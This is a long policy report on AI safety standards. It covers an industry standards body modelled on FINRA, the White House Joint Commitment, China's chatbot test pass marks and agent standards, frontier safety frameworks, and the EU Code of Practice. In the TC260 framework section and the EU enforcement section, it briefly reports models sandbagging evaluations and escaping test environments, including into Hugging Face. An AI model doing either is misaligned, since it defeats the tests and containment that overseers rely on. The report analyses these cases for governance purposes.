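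The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on developers to coordinate testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

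Almost everything known about the plan comes from unnamed people familiar with it. According to 李's summary of their account, the Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. For example, a promise to "test for cyber risks" could become a list of tests with a minimum number of attempts at each.

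The working group hadn't decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. Some members thought NIST's AI center lacked the resources for the job. The center's director, Chris Fall, had also resigned in July after about three months.

The group was considering prominent outsiders for the top positions, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the independent evaluator METR. It hadn't yet approached everyone on its list.

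### How FINRA works

Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's main tasks as writing and enforcing rules, monitoring the markets for manipulation, licensing securities professionals and resolving disputes.

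A broker who keeps buying and selling shares in a customer's account just to earn commissions is breaking the rules of FINRA, and its examiners may notice the pattern when they go through the firm's records. FINRA can then fine the firm, suspend the broker or, in a serious case, expel the firm. Since nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, expulsion normally puts a firm out of that business. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules and inspects FINRA itself.

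The planned Standards Authority lacks several of these features, or its founders have yet to decide on them:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages that deal with the public | Voluntary at first | Undecided |
| Money | Mainly members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority | Not announced |
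| Rules | Brokers' conduct, mostly with SEC approval | Model tests and benchmarks | Testing, incident reports, safety practices and auditors |
| Checks | Examines firms and monitors markets | Tests models before release | Supports outside tests; own testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later no US release | Not announced |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |

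The most important differences are in membership, penalties and supervision. If a member of the Standards Authority released a model without the agreed tests, the worst consequence might be bad publicity. In the example of the two developers, bad publicity would have to cost a company $200 million to change its decision. It may sometimes cost that much, especially for a company whose customers are banks and hospitals, but a developer can't count on its rivals to believe it will.

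The authority might also cover too few of those rivals. 李 reports that the first round of assessments was expected to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

FINRA has critics despite its powers. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who says some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors about high-risk firms by labeling them "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. FINRA has compulsory membership and a government supervisor, so these criticisms are discouraging for an AI industry body that would start with neither.

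### The Joint Commitment

The White House produced an agreement with more companies but less detail. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their leaders met President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, explains what they involve:

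- **Controls:** the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- **Internal oversight:** the responsible staff have enough authority to prevent models from hacking into systems.
- **Independent audits:** outsiders assess the company's arrangements.
- **Board oversight:** an independent committee of the board reviews reports on the controls.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that publicly promises audits but doesn't follow through. But Duball points out that Trump didn't include the commission in his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors.

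Zuckerberg called the commitment "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

Auditors need a standard to audit against. Suppose two auditors check whether a company's safety staff have enough authority to stop a dangerous model. One might accept a written policy, while the other might insist on evidence that the staff had delayed a release, and both could say they had carried out an independent audit. Settling such questions with a common standard is probably the most useful thing the Standards Authority could do for the Joint Commitment.

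Developers have since made more promises. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after a meeting with King Charles III. The principles are further from a testable standard than the Standards Authority's plans are.

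### Appia: from standards to assessment criteria

Another industry project is meant to make compliance with existing standards easier to check. In June 2026, OpenAI announced the Appia Foundation, which it helped to found. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit best known for supporting open-source software, hosts Appia. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards and other frameworks into practical criteria for assessors.

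This might help, for example, in assessing the CV-screening company from the earlier sections. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for the company to validate its software but doesn't specify how. A specification could list the test results the assessor should ask for and what a complete test report contains. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations suggests some of the contents: the version of the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods testers used to bring out its abilities, and the checks they made on the results.

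Appia also intends its specifications to work across the supply chain. If an outside assessor had already examined the CV company's licensed language model against shared criteria, the company could reuse that evidence and focus on testing its own ranking feature. The model's developer would also avoid answering separate questionnaires from thousands of customers.

Unlike the Standards Authority, Appia wouldn't mainly set new rules for frontier models. Its value depends on whether assessors and regulators accept its specifications. If the CV company met Appia's criteria, for instance, a European authority still wouldn't have to presume that the company complied with the AI Act.

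### Can an industry body be independent?

Critics doubt that companies will write demanding rules for themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea of AI laboratories policing themselves. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making Hassabis's system compulsory. Hassabis's plan does include a compulsory stage, but the three companies can't create one without a government.

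The most detailed criticism is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. They think a body like FINRA, which the SEC oversees, could be a reasonable answer, but only if its designers solve several problems first. Having companies fund their own evaluators creates a conflict of interest, as it did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A public majority on the board helps, but the public members may develop conflicts of their own over time.

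Access is another problem. Developers currently decide release by release whether to give evaluators access, and they do so under non-disclosure agreements, so an evaluator that finds too many problems might not be invited back. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an attractive target for spies. And allied governments may be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that American companies pay for.

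Nguyen and colleagues recommend that only money from outside the AI industry pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies' money should go to testing infrastructure that every evaluator could use. This division seems sensible because a developer could gain much more by weakening a definition than by corrupting a computer cluster. However, it would prevent Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from funding the part of the Standards Authority that writes the standards.

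Hassabis answers that a good evaluator needs industry money to pay for computing power and compete for talented staff. Gadinis offers a different defence, based on accounting. Professional bodies founded an international committee for accounting standards in 1973, and for decades it was essentially a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001, a board of full-time members who had given up their ties to firms replaced the committee, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

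Gadinis also warns against direct government control. He argues that, after a Supreme Court decision in June, the president can dismiss the head of almost any federal agency, so an AI regulator would follow the White House's wishes. He therefore wants an independent standard-setter and a separate group of auditors. Accounting history supports his view that an industry club can become independent, but the change took 28 years and a regulator that could withhold recognition. A legislature could put similar pressure on the Standards Authority by refusing to recognise its standards until it had an independent board.

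### The antitrust problem

If the two developers in the example agreed to test for another month, they would also be agreeing, as competitors, to keep a product from their customers. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and in September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company of making one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*, the plaintiffs believe that binding safety rules should come from governments, which are accountable to the public.

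AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

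The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most of what they plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, before companies carry out an agreement, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge it. Lawyers were still divided in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection.

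The answer probably depends on the type of agreement. A shared form for incident reports leaves each company free to decide when to release its models and what to charge. A coordinated slowdown would not, though it would do the most to relieve the pressure to cut corners. Rules for certifying auditors fall in between, because they could exclude small developers if only expensive auditors qualified.

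In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A private Standards Authority without a government supervisor couldn't use that defence.

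## The Chinese approach: the state writes the tests and the pass marks

Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it can look up how safe the chatbot has to be in a national standard. In one test, at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be free of 31 listed risks. In a separate test, the chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

Supporters argue that the government should set safety requirements because the public holds it responsible for safety. If a chatbot gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice, the public will expect the government to act, whoever wrote the company's safety policy. Officials who check services before launch also need precise requirements. Two officials who count the failures among 1,000 answers should get roughly the same number, but they might well disagree about whether a service has an "appropriate level of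 accuracy".

宜 (2026) makes a similar case in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, a Chinese news report on a planned standard for AI agents. Testable requirements would give regulators a legal basis for supervising products and deciding which ones may enter the market, while leaving companies room to innovate.

### How a recommended standard gains force

China has two main kinds of national standard. Those with the code GB are mandatory, and the country's standardisation law bars companies from selling products or providing services that don't meet them. The code GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is voluntary in itself.

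By April 2026 the committee TC260 had published over 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. TC260 also issues technical documents and practice guides, which don't have the status of national standards. The English titles vary between "safety" and "security" because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, as the translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, point out.

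The main standard for chatbots, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended. But China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which have been binding since 2023, require a safety assessment and registration for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document that makes the Interim Measures more specific and practical.

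The final text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), likewise states that it supports registration and testing. A company could propose another way to show that its chatbot is safe, but it would have to persuade the officials who decide on its registration, so most companies will probably find it easier to follow the standard. Unlike a provider that follows a cited European standard, a Chinese company that passes every test has no presumption of conformity to rely on if the regulator still objects.

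TC260 first tried out the requirements in a less formal document, TC260-003, published in February 2024. AGORA's archived translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, shows that this document already covered training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. A draft of the national standard followed in May 2024. The authorities issued the final version in April 2025, and it took effect that November.

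### The 31 risks

The standard groups the risks under five headings. An annex suggests how many test questions a question bank should contain for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
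| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance | 20 |

Many of these categories are older than generative AI. Conventus Law found that the prohibitions in the earlier draft generally matched those in China's existing rules on online content.

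### How a chatbot takes the test

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to offer a general-purpose chatbot. Before collecting training data from a website, it has to check a random sample of the content, and if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't use the site. For example, if six of every hundred posts on a forum insult people from a particular province, the company can't use any of the forum's posts. It repeats the check after collection, and then filters everything it has kept.

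An assessor later examines the filtered data and the chatbot itself. The annex gives these sample sizes and pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
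| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 from another bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The pass mark for training data is higher when software does the checking, presumably because software overlooks problems that a person would notice.

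The 90% applies to the model's raw output, so the start-up can't pass by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. It must also screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

A chatbot that declined every sensitive question would pass the first refusal test, with 300 refusals out of 300. But to pass the second, it can refuse at most 15 of 300 questions, drawn from a bank that must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups and history. The chatbot might have to explain how the National People's Congress chooses a president, for example, while refusing to help someone write a call to overthrow the government.

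Only some of these numbers are requirements. The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit for data sources are in the main text, while the sample sizes, the refusal rates and the pass marks for filtered data are in an annex "for reference". A company could in principle defend a different sample size, but an official who uses the annex as a checklist will expect the numbers listed there.

The state also doesn't supply the questions, though the standard specifies how large a question bank should be and which risks it should cover. Outside checks are important because a company that writes its own questions can choose fairly mild ones, since the definition requires only that they be capable of producing risky answers. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on TC260's latest governance framework, quotes a researcher describing a system that combines companies' self-assessments with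 third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

### Compulsory labels

The standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, has been mandatory since September 2025. It requires a visible or audible notice that AI made the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that platforms can read. TC260 first covered labelling in a voluntary practice guide in 2023, about two years before it became a legal duty.

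Labels suit a mandatory standard because an inspector can check whether they are there. They are less reliable once the content spreads, because someone can remove both labels by taking a screenshot of a labelled image and cropping out the notice.

### What the pass marks gain and what they miss

In China, a start-up knows the target before it spends money on training and has to meet the same target as Alibaba, whereas the European drafts let each provider choose its own. A company that fails the Chinese test can see which answers failed and retrain its model on similar questions.

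However, under a single pass rate, an answer that repeats a mild stereotype about accountants counts as much as one that encourages a reader to stop taking insulin. The average can also hide a serious weakness. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the seven risks to other people's rights might account for only the minimum of 140 questions, or 7%. If a chatbot defamed someone, invaded their privacy or endangered their health in all 140 answers, and made no other mistakes, it would still score about 93% and pass.

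The tests are stricter on political content. Three of the eight risks under "socialist core values" are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism. A chatbot that failed only on these might also score above 90% in the main test. But the bank of questions to refuse has to cover every risk in the first two groups, with at least 20 questions on each risk. If a bank of 500 had the minimum 60 questions on the three political risks and the chatbot answered them all, it would refuse at most 88% of the bank and fail. The annex doesn't require this bank to include questions about privacy, defamation or health.

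The other risks in the first group are more mixed. Many countries restrict terrorist propaganda and incitement to ethnic hatred, so a foreign regulator might want to test for those too. "False and harmful information" could mean a fake cancer cure or an accurate report that officials dispute. A chatbot's pass rate therefore covers both harm to users and offence to the state, and a foreign buyer can't tell from the total how well the chatbot did on each.

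The tests also judge answers one at a time. The standard lists gender and age discrimination, but an assessor looking for discriminatory statements would miss the CV-screening software's 18-point gap for people with career breaks, because no single ranking was offensive.

Even precise requirements may not be enforceable. In the introduction to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China text, CSET says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because competition in the Chinese AI industry is intense and companies update their models quickly. A start-up might pass the tests in March and replace its model in May. If the update is important, the company must then assess the new model's safety, but it runs that assessment itself.

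Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), acknowledged other gaps in September 2026. He told state media that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, 央广网 reported. GB/T 45654-2025 already calls for providers to inspect their models for backdoors. But it sets no pass mark for this, which is understandable because nobody can count the backdoors an inspection missed.

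### TC260's governance framework

TC260 covers a wider range of risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The framework classifies risks and recommends ways to reduce them. It isn't a national standard, but it gives companies and regulators an idea of what future standards might cover. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates let the Cyberspace Administration keep its influence over AI policy.

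The first version covered weaknesses in AI systems and risks from using them. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics, and gave recommendations for each stage of a system's life. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that Version 2.0 showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control over AI.

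The committee released version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, under the regulator's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version focuses more on AI agents. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explains that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when overseeing AI products.

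TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive testers or hide their real abilities, which could undermine the question-bank tests. It mentions reports of models that recognised they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, and of others that broke out of test environments and into outside systems to improve their scores. The committee accepts that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less trustworthy. If a chatbot can recognise an official test question, a pass rate of 95% may be a poor guide to how it answers ordinary users.

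### Standards for agents

A question bank is also a poor test of an agent, because an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. For example, it could delete a customer's files and then report the deletion politely and accurately.

Chinese standards bodies have started with how AI agents connect. Li (2026) reported in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* that China released seven national standards in June 2026 on how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and use outside tools. Cao (2026) compared the identity system to an ID card in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. In the United States, NIST's staff were still publishing articles on the principles of agent identity in October.

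China is preparing a mandatory standard on agent security, which would cover agents offered to the public. The national standardisation authority approved the project in July 2026, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is among the lead drafters. 宜 calls it the world's first compulsory standard of its kind.

The proposal that SESEC saw in the spring covered identity, permissions, tool use, activity logs, human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown. For instance, if a user asked an agent to tidy an inbox and it was about to delete 3,000 emails, the standard might require it to ask first, and to stop at once if the user changed their mind.

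TC260 is also drafting a mandatory standard for chatbots that imitate human companions. The regulator issued binding measures on these services in April 2026, but the leaders of TC260's working group on AI security expect the standard to be approved only in April 2027. Companies will therefore have the general rules about a year before the technical details. European providers face a larger version of the same problem.

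The working group was new in 2026. At its first meeting, its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for work on frontier risks before they appear and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Mutual recognition would be easier for tests of agents' permissions than for tests of political speech, because a Chinese bank and a German one both want an agent to stay out of accounts it isn't authorised to open.

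SESEC reports that some of those involved object to making the agent standard mandatory, because the definition of an agent is still unclear, the technology is immature and binding rules could hold back innovation. The unclear definition seems the most serious objection, because a company has to know whether its product is an agent before it can obey the standard. For example, if the definition covers any program that can use a tool, a chatbot that looks up the weather might need an emergency shutdown.

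## Do the standards cover the risks of the most capable models?

The CV-screening company knows what its software is for, who will use it and roughly whom it could harm, but the developer of the language model inside that software knows much less. Other customers may use the same model to look for security flaws in a hospital's network or to plan an experiment with a virus, and nobody can list all its uses before release.

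Some people think the general risk management standards can cover the risks of the most capable models. ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any kind of risk, so a developer could add biological weapons to its list of risks and follow the same steps as for any other risk. Others think frontier models need their own standards, because the general ones contain nothing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or what to do if it has them. JTC 21 is writing the European draft on risk management, prEN 18228, for high-risk systems such as hiring software, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

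Meanwhile, developers have written their own rules. At or after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Most frameworks use capability thresholds. The developer names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it would become a serious problem, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches it. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can substantially help a biology student make a known pathogen, the developer will release the model only with a filter on biology questions and will guard the model's files more closely against theft.

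### Comparing the frameworks with the standards

The most detailed comparison of these frameworks with general standards came from a group led by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in October 2025. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. They compared them mainly with ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, and also drew on ISO's guide to safety in standards (Guide 51) and the risk management standard for medical devices (ISO 14971). They went through the process stage by stage:

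| Stage | Developers' frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Capability thresholds, usually described in words and seldom justified | Criteria based on the likelihood and consequences of harm |
| Identifying risks | A fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A procedure for finding all reasonably foreseeable risks |
| Analysing them | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with quick tests that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, which together give an estimate of the risk |
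| Deciding what to do | Specific consequences, such as Meta's "stop development" | A wider range of options, with a record of how the organisation chose |
| Reducing the risk | Measures specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | A general order of measures, and a check on the risk that remains |

The frameworks are also stronger on outside testing, which risk standards rarely mention. Some frameworks have procedures for reporting serious incidents, a subject that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address.

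The most serious gap in the frameworks is probably that their thresholds aren't tied to an amount of risk. Aviation engineers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but a typical AI threshold describes only what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to do harm with it or how bad the harm would be. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a given level represents the same risk for biological weapons as for automated AI research.

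Suppose a developer trying to close this gap estimates that its model would raise a malicious group's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 0.1% to 0.3%, that 20 such groups try each year, and that each success would kill 10,000 people on average. The model would then add 20 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths a year. A filter that kept nine in ten of these groups from getting any help would reduce this to 40.

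Nobody knows how many groups there are. Without any filter, the model adds 40 expected deaths if there are two groups and 4,000 if there are 200. Aviation has records of millions of flights, whereas frontier developers are estimating the frequency of something that has hardly ever happened. But a developer that releases the model is relying on some guess about these numbers anyway, and writing it down would at least let a biologist or an intelligence agency challenge it.

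A harder problem is that the general standards begin with the intended use and its context. Ziosi and colleagues concede that it's uncertain how a developer of general-purpose models should do this. They suggest that developers could learn about outside uses through contracts with customers and monitoring after release. Developers could also assess their own internal use of a model, where they know the context. These steps would help with foreseeable uses, but monitoring would come too late to prevent harm caused by the first malicious user.

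Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two traditions. A developer would keep its capability thresholds but have to justify them and connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm. It would assess the risk before and after adding safeguards, and decide in advance which results would make it strengthen the safeguards, withhold the model or stop developing it. It would also specify when outside experts must be involved.

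The comparison covers published documents, so a company may have been doing more than its framework describes. Several developers have since revised their frameworks. Still, the findings favour a mixed answer over either of the simpler ones. The general standards already contained most of what the frameworks lacked, but were themselves missing mainly technical knowledge about AI.

### The EU's Code of Practice

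The European Commission released the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with "systemic risk", the term the EU's AI Act uses for risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

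A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter commits to a framework much like those above, and also to estimating the probability and severity of harm. In METR's (2025) example of such a framework, the developer compares its results with risk tiers, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it considers the risk acceptable.

Much of this was familiar to developers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of a draft of the Code, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety measures. But a relevant passage doesn't show that the company was already doing everything the measure required.

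The Code is more ambitious than the European standards in how it defines "state of the art". It uses the term to mean "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice, while prEN 18228 uses it to mean generally accepted good practice. Signatories will often have to reach this forefront, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. This makes sense for models whose risks change within months, but it's harder for an inspector to check because researchers disagree about where the forefront is.

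The Code isn't a standard, and signing it is voluntary. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers may use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for these models is published, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission hasn't requested such a standard yet. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

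These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). It can also make a developer withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

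The powers came slightly too late to be used when OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, Gao reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October, critics were also attacking the pace and resources of enforcement.

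Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code, Kroet (2025) reported. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign and said that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list either. The number of signatures is a poor measure of coverage, since many of the smaller companies probably have no model with systemic risk. The absence of Meta and the main Chinese developers matters because the AI Office must assess whatever methods they choose without the Code as a shared reference.

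### Who is responsible inside the company

The Code's text needs interpretation in places. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, is a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which deals with responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. The commitment has three measures. The first requires the company to allocate four responsibilities:

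- **Risk ownership:** managing a particular risk.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking how they manage it.
- **Assurance:** examining whether the arrangements work.
- **Oversight:** supervising all of this at the top of the company.

For example, the head of a research division might be responsible for the risk of cyberattacks, a central risk team might monitor it, internal auditors might check how well it is managed, and a board committee might oversee all of them. If the head of research also chaired the committee, nobody would be in a good position to tell her that she had underestimated the risk.

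The second measure requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Ziosi and colleagues had found that most developers' frameworks were vague about resources or didn't mention them. The third requires a healthy risk culture, which is much harder to audit.

The Commission's report concentrates on the first measure because the Commission thinks it most needs clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist. It also traces the three measures to practices in other safety-critical industries, which supports the case for general standards, at least for how a company is organised. A board can supervise the risk of a cyberattack much as it would the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant, but the difficulty is knowing what evidence to ask for.

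### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less than the Code. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to describe in their published frameworks how they use standards, but they don't have to adopt any. A developer could probably comply by writing that it used ISO 31000 for its internal governance and found no suitable standard for biological testing.

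The description still has legal consequences, because developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a developer writes that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, it must follow that standard until it changes the framework, and it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Unfortunately, this gives cautious developers a reason to mention as few standards as possible.

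New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require large developers to publish a framework and explain how they incorporate standards. Neither state takes a position on whether the general standards are good enough for frontier models, but the published explanations could show which ones developers find useful.

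### How complete the frameworks are

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has outside experts grade AI companies twice a year. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), they considered evidence up to 3 June. Their grades for safety frameworks ran from B− to F:

| Developer | Grade | Main criticism or gap |
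|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | Weakened its promise to pause development on its own |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leaders can override the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Unclear who has the authority to stop a release |
| Meta | C− | Thresholds undisclosed; board has no power over releases |
| xAI | D | No defined decision-maker, audit or oversight body |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D− | No published framework |
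| DeepSeek, Mistral | F | No published framework |

The reviewers found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative, a weakness that Ziosi and colleagues had described the previous autumn. They also criticised developers for making some commitments depend on what competitors do. This is understandable when a company fears losing its market to a less careful rival, but it means the weakest framework in the industry can weaken all the others. A common standard could prevent this if enough developers had to follow it.

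Mistral's F seems odd because it signed the Code, which commits developers of models with systemic risk to adopt a framework. This may be because the Code requires developers to give their frameworks to the AI Office but not always to publish them in full. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and says it can't verify companies' claims. Its grades could therefore reflect how much a company publishes and how well its documents are written, as well as the quality of its safety work.

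The Index isn't fully independent evidence for the Oxford findings either. It uses indicators from SaferAI, a French non-profit whose staff helped write the Oxford comparison. These indicators follow the usual steps of risk management, so reviewers who use them will tend to notice when something in the general standards is missing.

### What the standards bodies have begun

ISO and the IEC have no published standard specifically for the risks of frontier models. The closest project is a "preliminary work item" in their joint committee, SC 42, on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. James Gealy of SaferAI, who co-wrote the Oxford comparison, leads the project, according to Z/Yen's page for a podcast recorded in May, *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). At this stage, experts explore whether a standard is worth writing, before any vote on a formal proposal.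 The item wasn't among the projects ISO listed in June.

Several other projects cover parts of the subject:

| Project | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary item, no public number | Safety of AI models, systems and applications | Preliminary, May 2026 |
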